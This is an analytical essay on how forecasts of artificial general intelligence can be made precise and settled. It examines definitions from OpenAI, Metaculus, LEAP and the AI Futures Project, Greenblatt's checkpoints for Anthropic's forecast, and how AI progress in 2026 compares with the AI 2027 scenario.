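OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The company has also described it as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans this meant, and smarter at what. A machine could meet one definition but not the other. For example, it could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be unable to run a payroll department for a month without help.

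In the podcast interview in which Altman called AGI very close, he spoke as if there were a threshold that GPT-5.6 had nearly reached. By early September he was calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he continued to use it. These statements don't contradict each other, since someone can dislike a term and still think AI is close to meeting any sensible definition of it. But if the term is irrelevant, nobody can hold Altman to a forecast that used it.

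OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft contained a provision that AGI would trigger, so the two companies had a reason to settle what counted as AGI. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the contract no longer depended on AGI and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, so OpenAI loses nothing by using it as one.

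Four days after Astra launched, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, was confident that somebody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

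Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University had already declared in a 2023 essay that AGI was here. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas reasons that generality and skill are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any task put into words.

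These declarations make older forecasts harder to judge. In December 2025, Musk said that xAI could reach AGI within a couple of years, perhaps in 2026. By Huang's standard, AGI arrived in 2026, although a rival company built it. By Walsh's standard, it had not arrived by September, and by the standard of the 2023 essay, it already existed when Musk spoke. Almost any forecaster can therefore find a respected person whose definition makes the forecast true.

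The lack of a definition makes it just as hard to deny that AGI has arrived. Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI, "because there is no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" to judge it by. This is a good reason to reject Brockman's claim as unproven, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Popper compared accepting an observation to a jury's verdict, which people reach by agreement under an existing legal code. Huang, Walsh and Johnson had no comparable set of rules for judging whether AGI had arrived when they gave their views in September 2026.

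Changing a definition can make a forecast easier to test. Shane Legg did this for his old forecast by distinguishing "minimal" from "full" AGI more than two years before the date fell due. Had he waited until January 2029, the change would have looked like an evasion. A forecaster who wants to change the definition can also keep the old forecast on the record, grade it by its original meaning, and make a new one under the new definition.

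### How newspapers exaggerated a delay

Outsiders can also misjudge a forecast because they misread it. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had postponed their dates. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Both men had done so, but the AI Futures Project responded by listing three errors in the coverage.

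The project says that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror made one error by implying that its members had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027.

Comparing different kinds of dates can exaggerate how far a forecast has moved. The Washington Post compared the modal year in the title *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years, but measuring from 2027 makes the delay look like three and a half.

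The Guardian, The Independent, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post also compared the old modal year with a third kind of date, the output of the project's new computer model when every input is set to its median. This can differ substantially from the median forecast. Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs that different teams are pursuing at the same time, and each has an independent 50% chance of success within three years. With both inputs set to their medians, the model's output is three years. But the chance that both teams succeed within three years is only 25%, so the median forecast for AGI is more than three years away.

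Finally, the same four newspapers treated the default date on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, when it was based on Lifland's settings. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did, so the mix-up could easily make Kokotajlo's change of mind look larger than it was.

The project accepted part of the blame. It said comparing modal years with medians was wrong "but tricky", because "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". The website had said whose settings it was using, but the project changed the default settings to Kokotajlo's.

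The old median, 2028, was public from the start, though not where most people would see it. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

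So Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't invent the distinction afterwards to excuse a failure. But they chose a memorable title and left readers to find the qualification themselves. A scenario called *AI 2028 or Later* would probably have attracted less attention, and fewer journalists would have misreported it.

### Honest uncertainty and evasion

A forecaster who gives probabilities shouldn't be judged on a single year. In the invented forecast in the first section, 2028 was the most likely year for AGI, but its probability was only 15%. If critics count every other outcome as a failure, they will call this forecaster wrong 85% of the time, even if all the probabilities are right. Forecasters who see others treated this way will stop naming years and say "soon" instead, which makes their claims harder to check.

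Uncertainty excuses a missed prediction only to the extent that the forecaster stated it in advance. In February 2026 Amodei gave the "country of geniuses" about even odds of arriving within one or two years and a 90% chance of arriving within ten. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, he can fairly reply that he allowed for that. He could not fairly say the same in March 2036, because he gave only a 10% chance of it taking that long. A forecaster who says only that AGI "could" arrive sets no date after which this defence stops working.

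How forecasters treat unfavorable results also shows whether they are uncertain or evasive. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI progress in 2025 with their scenario and reported about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a more favorable 75%, which they also published but judged a worse measure. By July 2026, new data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

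They also admitted an error in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. They wrote that the model had been wrong, although an unlikely result doesn't strictly refute a forecast and they could have called it bad luck or blamed METR's estimate. They then looked for the faulty assumption, without reaching a firm conclusion, and made new forecasts.

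This is close to what Popper admired in the astronomers, but some of the new forecasts are riskier than others. The group's 35–65% range for AI that beats top experts before 2028 is so close to even odds that neither outcome would count strongly against it. Its members all think the Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, which is a riskier forecast, but a company's managers may be the only people who can tell whether it has arrived.

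## What makes a prediction about AGI possible to settle?

A prediction about AGI can be settled if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it came true. That requires a judge and a rule for cases nobody foresaw, in addition to an event, a date, a probability and a list of conditions.

### Six requirements

A forecast that people can settle therefore has:

- an event that they can observe
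- a deadline
- a probability
- conditions that they can check
- a named judge
- a rule for unclear cases

The event is usually the hardest part of a prediction to define. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much effort and help each side gets. The paper checks one claim, that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five kinds of definition. The claim passes under definitions based on task performance and fails under three other kinds. There was too little evidence to decide whether it passes under the fifth, which concerns replacing workers.

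A conditional prediction is easiest to settle when it lists its conditions. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when AI will write software better than the best programmers, assuming no catastrophe such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no significant disruption of supply chains. A delay from any other cause counts against the forecast.

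Whoever decides whether a prediction about AGI has come true shouldn't gain from the answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes asking of every definition who wrote it, who profits from each answer, who certifies that a system has met it, and who may change it. A company that sells AI may be right that its model is AGI, but buyers would want someone independent to check.

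A prediction about AGI needs a rule for settling unclear cases, as a test result from September 2026 shows. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an AI must work out the goal and rules of an unfamiliar environment without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. If two people had bet on whether Astra would reach 90%, they could both have claimed to have won.

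### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus opened its question about "weakly general" AI on 18 January 2020. The question resolves when someone publicly announces a single AI system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which the reader has to work out what "it" is
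- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT papers
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set a higher bar on the same site that August. The prediction market Manifold runs a copy of this question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* gives the criteria in full. Again, one system has to do everything:

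- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask difficult questions and try to expose the machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people
- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt

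Without the single-system rule, a company could connect a chatbot to a separate program for assembling model cars and call the pair general. Barnett's criteria therefore require the system to have abilities such as explaining its answers and reporting on its progress while it builds the model car. The AGI Society applies similar reasoning to OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it, so the discovery is not evidence of what Astra can do alone.

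Barnett's question resolves as soon as one of three things happens: someone demonstrates a system that meets all the criteria, a system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them, or a committee of Barnett and two AI experts of his choice decides by majority vote. Jensen Huang's announcement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived and Greg Brockman's talk of an "AGI era" would not meet the second condition, because neither man named a definition or a test, or said that Astra could assemble the Ferrari.

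Both questions were still open in June 2026, when the crowd's median forecast was 2028 for the weaker one and 2033 for the harder one. They stay open until about 2200, so forecasters set their own deadlines by assigning probabilities to different years.

The harder question doesn't say how many judges the machine has to fool. A later Metaculus question does, requiring at least half of the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. The harder question's criteria also appear to have changed after forecasting began, because they refer to APPS, which came out in 2021, and the question opened in August 2020. The change may well have been an improvement, but people who had already answered then had a forecast on record for a slightly different event from the one they had predicted.

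### When exact criteria drift from the idea

The four tests of the weaker question date from January 2020 and were meant to represent an AI with broad if modest abilities. The tests have stayed the same, while AI has developed in ways that would have been very hard to foresee then.

*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about an OpenAI agent that uses a computer, argues that the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020. That year OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, and DeepMind presented Agent57, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games. According to the essay, the question remained open because no single system had learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours.

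The game was a sensible choice. Players get few rewards and have to plan several moves ahead to earn one, so the criterion tests whether an AI can learn something new from little experience, as people can. But ARC-AGI-3 tests much the same ability, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of its levels. An AI company has little reason to spend time and money showing this ability again with a game from the 1980s. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem meets none of the four criteria, so the question could stay open for years after most people are sure of the answer.

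The SAT criterion is even more outdated. Language models learn from a large part of the web, which contains far more than ten old SAT papers. A strict judge could therefore disqualify a model for having seen too many of them, even if it does research in mathematics. The same problem affects the game, because a model that has read a walkthrough isn't learning from the screen alone. The Turing test criterion relies on the Loebner contest, which last took place in 2019, so somebody has to decide what would have passed.

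As a result, the crowd's date can mean two things. Those who read the criteria closely are predicting when someone will choose to run an old test on a new model and a judge will accept the result. Others may be predicting when AI will seem fairly general. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that people on forecasting sites constantly game the resolution criteria, and a question like this one rewards them for it.

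Loosening the criteria would bring back the original problem of everyone using their own definition. A better remedy is to allow a few failures. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that an AI that completed any eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Under such a rule, the question could be settled even if one task remained unsolved.

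### Greenblatt's version of Anthropic's forecast

Metaculus wrote its own questions. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried the harder task of replacing the vague terms in another person's forecast with conditions that people can observe.

Anthropic had made the forecast with varying degrees of confidence. In a March 2025 blog post about its advice to the US government, the company wrote that it expected powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027". In the advice itself, it said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but added that they would be built before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

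He then worked out from Dario Amodei's description what powerful AI should be able to do, and arrived at three kinds of automation:

- AI could carry out AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people do.
- In most of the relevant scientific fields, AI could take over virtually all the research that people at any one company or laboratory can do remotely.
- AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America at once.

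These are claims about ability, so a law that stopped companies from using the AI wouldn't make the forecast false. Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months, but allows six to be charitable. He says that if AI is obviously incapable of all three by the start of July 2027, the forecast was clearly false.

This meets the requirements for a deadline and a probability, and nearly meets the one for the event. But some outcomes would make the forecast neither clearly true nor clearly false. For example, by July 2027 AI might be able to run AI research by itself but not replace an accountant. The forecast would not have clearly failed, because Greenblatt regards automating AI research as the minimum that Anthropic predicted, but it would hardly have come true.

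He also doesn't say who would judge whether the prediction came true. Employees of AI companies should be able to tell fairly easily whether AI has automated their own research, but the other two kinds could take longer to establish, and a company might keep its best system to itself. Even then, Greenblatt expects strong public evidence to follow quickly. He set out what AI should have achieved at several points in 2026 if Anthropic was right.

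An outsider's version of a prediction doesn't bind the forecaster. Greenblatt asked to be corrected if he had misunderstood the prediction, and Amodei's statements in 2026 gave later dates and longer ranges. If the forecast has failed by July 2027, Amodei can therefore say he no longer held it, although Greenblatt had given him a clear version to accept or reject.

### What a company would give up

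The AI Futures Project writes its own milestones. It has largely abandoned the term AGI, using it only as a loose name for a group of more precise events, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines in numbers:

| Milestone | What the AI could do if it existed today |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace all the programmers in a leading AI project, which would then advance as fast as if it had only human programmers and no AI, using 5% of the project's computing power |
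| Superhuman AI Researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of copies of the best researcher, using 1% of the computing power |
| TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) | Automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do those jobs so well that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

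The limits on computing power exclude systems that would otherwise qualify but be useless in practice, such as a program that could replace every programmer at a company only by using all of the company's computers. To count as TED-AI, a system must be able to do any tenth of the jobs at once using no more than half of the country's AI computing power. Judging the AI as if it had arrived "today" also stops the standard from rising as people learn to work with better tools.

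The project explains the first two milestones to readers as a choice between keeping a company's human staff and keeping its AI. This choice is easy to picture and measures usefulness more directly than an exam does. But no sensible company will make it, since it can keep both.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discusses this difficulty on the blog Planned Obsolescence and separates three thresholds. AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make any progress at all without people, "parity" when losing the AI would slow the field down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. The AI Futures Project's choice between engineers and AI is a test of parity. Cotra thinks AI may already be near or past adequacy in AI research, and that nobody could easily tell, because no company would hand its research to an AI that could barely do it.

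She estimates that AI research might reach adequacy within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The same person, with the same view of the future, could therefore give dates three or more years apart for "AI will do AI research by itself", depending on which milestone they mean. She warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median time remaining for people who expect such milestones within a few years.

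One solution is to measure something else that moves with the milestone. The AI Futures Project at first used the METR time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has huge weaknesses, because it is unclear what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They now prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, which are closer to the milestone but harder for outsiders to check than a published test result.

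### A vote and a score

LEAP, the panel of experts and experienced forecasters, uses a demanding definition of AGI, and a vote decides whether a system meets it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on commercial sale that meets two criteria. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

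Three details make this definition unusually practical. A system has to be on sale, so a secret one in a laboratory doesn't count. The cost limit excludes systems that nobody could afford to use. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025, so it won't rise as they start to use AI.

LEAP counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panel agrees that it has. No one is going to test an AI in every occupation, and a vote lets the panel overlook a trivial exception, which the criteria for *Montezuma's Revenge* do not allow. But forecasters are then predicting the opinion of a few hundred people, who may disagree about what they have seen.

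The panel's date of 2050 is also conditional. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median answer to when this would happen if it does. If one person held both views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median would be around 2057.

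*A Definition of AGI* uses a test score instead of a vote to decide whether a system is AGI. The test gives up to ten points each for general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but none for storing long-term memories.

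Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system can earn nine points for speed without being able to retain what it learns, and he doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. His objection applies to intermediate scores but not to the definition of AGI itself, because a system without long-term memory can't score more than 90%. A forecast of "a score of 90% by 2028" could therefore come true with a system that has no long-term memory.

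One fault of the Metaculus criteria is their age. The paper avoids this by specifying abilities and sample tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by letting anyone test by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two testers may then arrive at different scores, and the paper doesn't name anyone to decide between them, so a forecast based on it also needs to name an examiner.

### The panel that was to verify AGI

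A great deal of money once depended on how OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI. Under their earlier agreements, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this clause through the companies' public statements.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", is too vague for a contract. According to documents reported by the news site The Information in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Accountants can estimate profits, so this was far easier to check than the charter's definition, but it was a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100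 billion from a narrow program that sells advertising, while a true AGI that its makers gave away would not qualify.

In October 2025 the companies added a judge. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Much depended on the panel's answer:

- OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel verified AGI.
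- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service until AGI.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which was a good reason to have an outside judge. But the announcement didn't identify the experts, who would choose them, or the definition they would apply. The process also began only if OpenAI made a declaration, so the panel couldn't have verified AGI that OpenAI had built but chosen not to declare.

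The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process remained the same, but an amendment that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced on 27 April removed the need for both. Under the amendment, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. Foley (2026) adds in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so the exclusive right had been weakening anyway.

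The two companies probably had more money and better lawyers for defining AGI than anyone else who has tried. After trying a profit target and a panel, they chose fixed dates and a cap on payments, which leave nothing to dispute.

### Rewriting "AGI is two years away"

Suppose that someone makes the claim on 1 January 2027 and agrees to be held to it. One possible version uses LEAP's cost limit and a sample of real work:

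| Requirement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A single AI system does at least 90 of 100 tasks as well as experienced professionals or better, at no more than five times their cost. The judges draw the tasks at random from the computer-based work in the US government's list of occupations. Each task takes a professional between an hour and two weeks. |
| Deadline | The system is on public sale by 31 December 2028. The judges finish testing by 30 June 2029. |
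| Probability | The forecaster publishes one number on 1 January 2027. |
| Conditions | The forecast is void if a law or a public agreement stops any of the three AI developers with the highest revenue in 2026 from training new models for six months or more before the deadline. |
| Judge | The forecaster picks two people and a sceptic picks two. These four pick a fifth. They hire professionals to grade the work without knowing who or what produced it. |
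| Unclear cases | Equal grades count as a success for the AI. Each system gets one attempt. If a developer refuses to let the judges test a system, that system fails. The majority of the judges decides anything else. |

The judges draw the tasks only after the deadline, so no company can train its AI on them. No single task can block a positive verdict. Some tasks last two weeks, which makes it hard for a system without lasting memory to pass. At an average of three working days per task, the test would take 300 days of professional work, plus the grading. That is expensive, but it is little compared with what companies spend on AI.

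Chance still affects the result. An AI that could do 85% of all such tasks would have about a 10% chance of succeeding on at least 90 out of 100, while one that could do 95% would pass about 99% of the time. Each system gets only one attempt because, with ten attempts on fresh samples, the weaker AI would have a 65% chance of passing at least once.

Demis Hassabis could reasonably reject this wording, because a system could pass without being able to discover general relativity. He would need a different event, but the other five requirements could stay almost the same.

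Once the judges have decided, the Brier score measures the prediction's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

| Stated probability | AGI arrives by the deadline | AGI does not arrive by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

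A forecaster who says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Saying 90% instead improves the score by 0.24 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.56 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score only if the true chance is above 70%. Someone who believes the chance is 50% but says 90% to get attention should expect an average score of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would get for saying 50%.

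## Can the prediction be tested before its date?

Even a precisely worded forecast of AGI by the end of 2028 can't be proven wrong before then. But AI would have to improve enormously first, so the forecast also implies something about how capable AI will be in 2027, which people can check sooner.

### Choosing a sign

An early test needs a sign that is more likely to appear if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. A believer might give a forecast a 50% chance, and a doubter 6%. One possible sign is that next year's AI models score higher on standard tests than this year's, which is 99% likely whether or not AGI is close. Another is that AI makes the engineers at a leading AI company three times as fast by next summer. Both people give this a 90% chance if the forecast is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong.

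| Sign | Believer, if it appears | Believer, if it doesn't | Doubter, if it appears | Doubter, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher test scores | 50% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| Engineers three times as fast | 75% | 12.5% | 16% | 0.9% |

If the engineers become three times as fast, the odds on the forecast triple, since 90 ÷ 30 = 3, and if they don't, the odds fall to a seventh of what they were. Higher test scores don't change either person's mind, because both expected them. The believer could still truthfully say every year that AI was improving as predicted.

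In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) checked the idea that AI would advance very fast in 2025 as companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. He had seen reasonable arguments for this. If they were right, the METR time horizon at 50% reliability might have reached eight hours by August, but it did not. The horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but there was no sudden jump.

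### Greenblatt's checkpoints for Anthropic

Later that year, Greenblatt examined Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI, meaning AI above Nobel-prize level in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. He wanted earlier signs that Anthropic expected to see and he did not. The company had given only one that he knew of, a claim about code, so he worked out others himself in his post for Redwood Research.

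He started from the *AI 2027* scenario and thought that AI in October 2025 was roughly where the scenario had it in June 2025. In the scenario, powerful AI came 27 months after that point. Only 17 months were left until March 2027, so each step would have to take about 60% as long as in the scenario. He also assumed that progress would be fairly smooth.

In the resulting schedule, a speed-up of three means that AI is as useful to the company as having its research engineers do everything, including meetings, three times as fast.

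| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of engineering task that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower. He forecast that AI in December 2026 would be about where this schedule put it in March, with engineers working 1.75 times as fast. METR's trend pointed to a time horizon of 16 hours by then, and he guessed that the horizon for a company's own engineering work would be half that, about one working day. This was his main reason for giving Anthropic's forecast only a 6% chance.

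He also wrote that he would raise the 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI was making engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks of several weeks. That would multiply the odds by only about 2.8, because he thought progress could still be slow after June. He thought Anthropic should admit its mistake if 2026 went as he expected.

According to Anthropic staff, the company's engineers reached the first two checkpoints early. The AI Futures Project reports that the speed-up in coding in the company's surveys rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times in April 2026. But METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's own study in February found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2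 times, though METR suspected that this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

Greenblatt privately estimated a multiplier of 1.7 for all the labour in AI research, a figure the AI Futures Project cited in August. His figure for engineering alone was presumably higher, but it would have to be much higher to reach the June checkpoint. He described the sign carefully but did not say who would measure it, so his rule gives 15% to someone who believes Anthropic's staff and closer to 6% to someone who believes him.

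The evidence for September suggests the opposite. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must work for that to happen. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9 (the square of 2 to 3). Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to a factor of about 10. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about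 12.

Greenblatt's own arithmetic supports the same conclusion. In 2025 he guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues now attribute a speed-up of that size to AI at Anthropic. If both estimates are right, engineers there are working about ten times as fast, roughly twice what the September checkpoint required.

The December checkpoint looks harder to reach. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Research engineering could be automated before research as a whole, but December 2026 would still be early.

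Anthropic's forecast has not failed, because its deadline has not passed. As of early December 2026, Greenblatt's cut-off, the start of July 2027, is almost seven months away.

### Two claims that have fallen due

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that in "three to six months" AI would be writing 90% of the code, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all" of it. The first deadline was September 2025 at the latest, and the second was March 2026.

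In late 2025, Greenblatt believed that AI was not yet writing 90% of code, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. Amodei had said "the code" without specifying whose. At Anthropic, AI was probably already writing most of the code that engineers added to the company's shared programs, and a larger share of short, single-use scripts. Counting only Anthropic's code, including those scripts, gives a much higher figure than counting all the world's software.

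In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). So the claim came true for Anthropic at most about a year late, and possibly less, since Claude may have passed 90% in an earlier month. We can't tell from this figure whether the claim came true for programmers in general.

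Even if the prediction had come exactly true, it would have been weak evidence about powerful AI. When Claude was writing a large share of Anthropic's code in 2025, employees said it made them only 20–40% faster. According to the same filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast.

OpenAI's claim was more useful because it was about automating AI research. In October 2025 Sam Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached the first goal (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). It described the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction,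 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

That is on time, and it favours people who expected fast progress, since Greenblatt had forecast that AI would typically manage tasks of nearly a day by the end of 2026. But OpenAI chose the goal and judged the result. The claim of "including" tasks of a few days doesn't establish how often the system succeeds at them, and a real intern can also learn on the job and notice that a task is the wrong one. OpenAI also may not have meant its dates as forecasts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented them as internal goals and said the company might be "quite wrong" about them.

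### How closely AI has followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* offers more to check because it describes the years before AGI in detail and attaches numbers. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that he and his coauthors tried to get the main points right, then filled in specifics they knew were individually unlikely. One wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the scenario, and its overall pace is a better measure of its accuracy.

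The AI Futures Project compares each number it can measure with the scenario's path and estimates how fast AI is progressing relative to the scenario. At a pace of 75%, AI takes four months to make the progress the scenario predicts for three. In August 2026 the project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. That is somewhat faster than the 65% Lifland and Kokotajlo had reported for 2025.

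Second Thoughts carries a criticism that the 65% figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. Many people who doubted that AGI was near would also have expected better scores and more data centres, so the most informative measure on the list was how much AI sped up research. That speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, by far the furthest behind of all the measures. One author replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since overtaken it.

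The August update partly explains the weak result for research. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began, so the later figures looked worse against the original path. They also dropped some old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. They skipped one about the largest Chinese AI company's computing budget because they lacked data.

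Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They suspected the survey was flawed, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but forecasters who doubt only the measures that went badly will overrate their own accuracy. They also conceded a clear miss on China. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, and it had not done so.

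Kokotajlo estimated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if AI continued at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 if it continued at 60%. As a result, he moved his own forecast for the Automated Coder one month earlier.

### The forecast that failed in November

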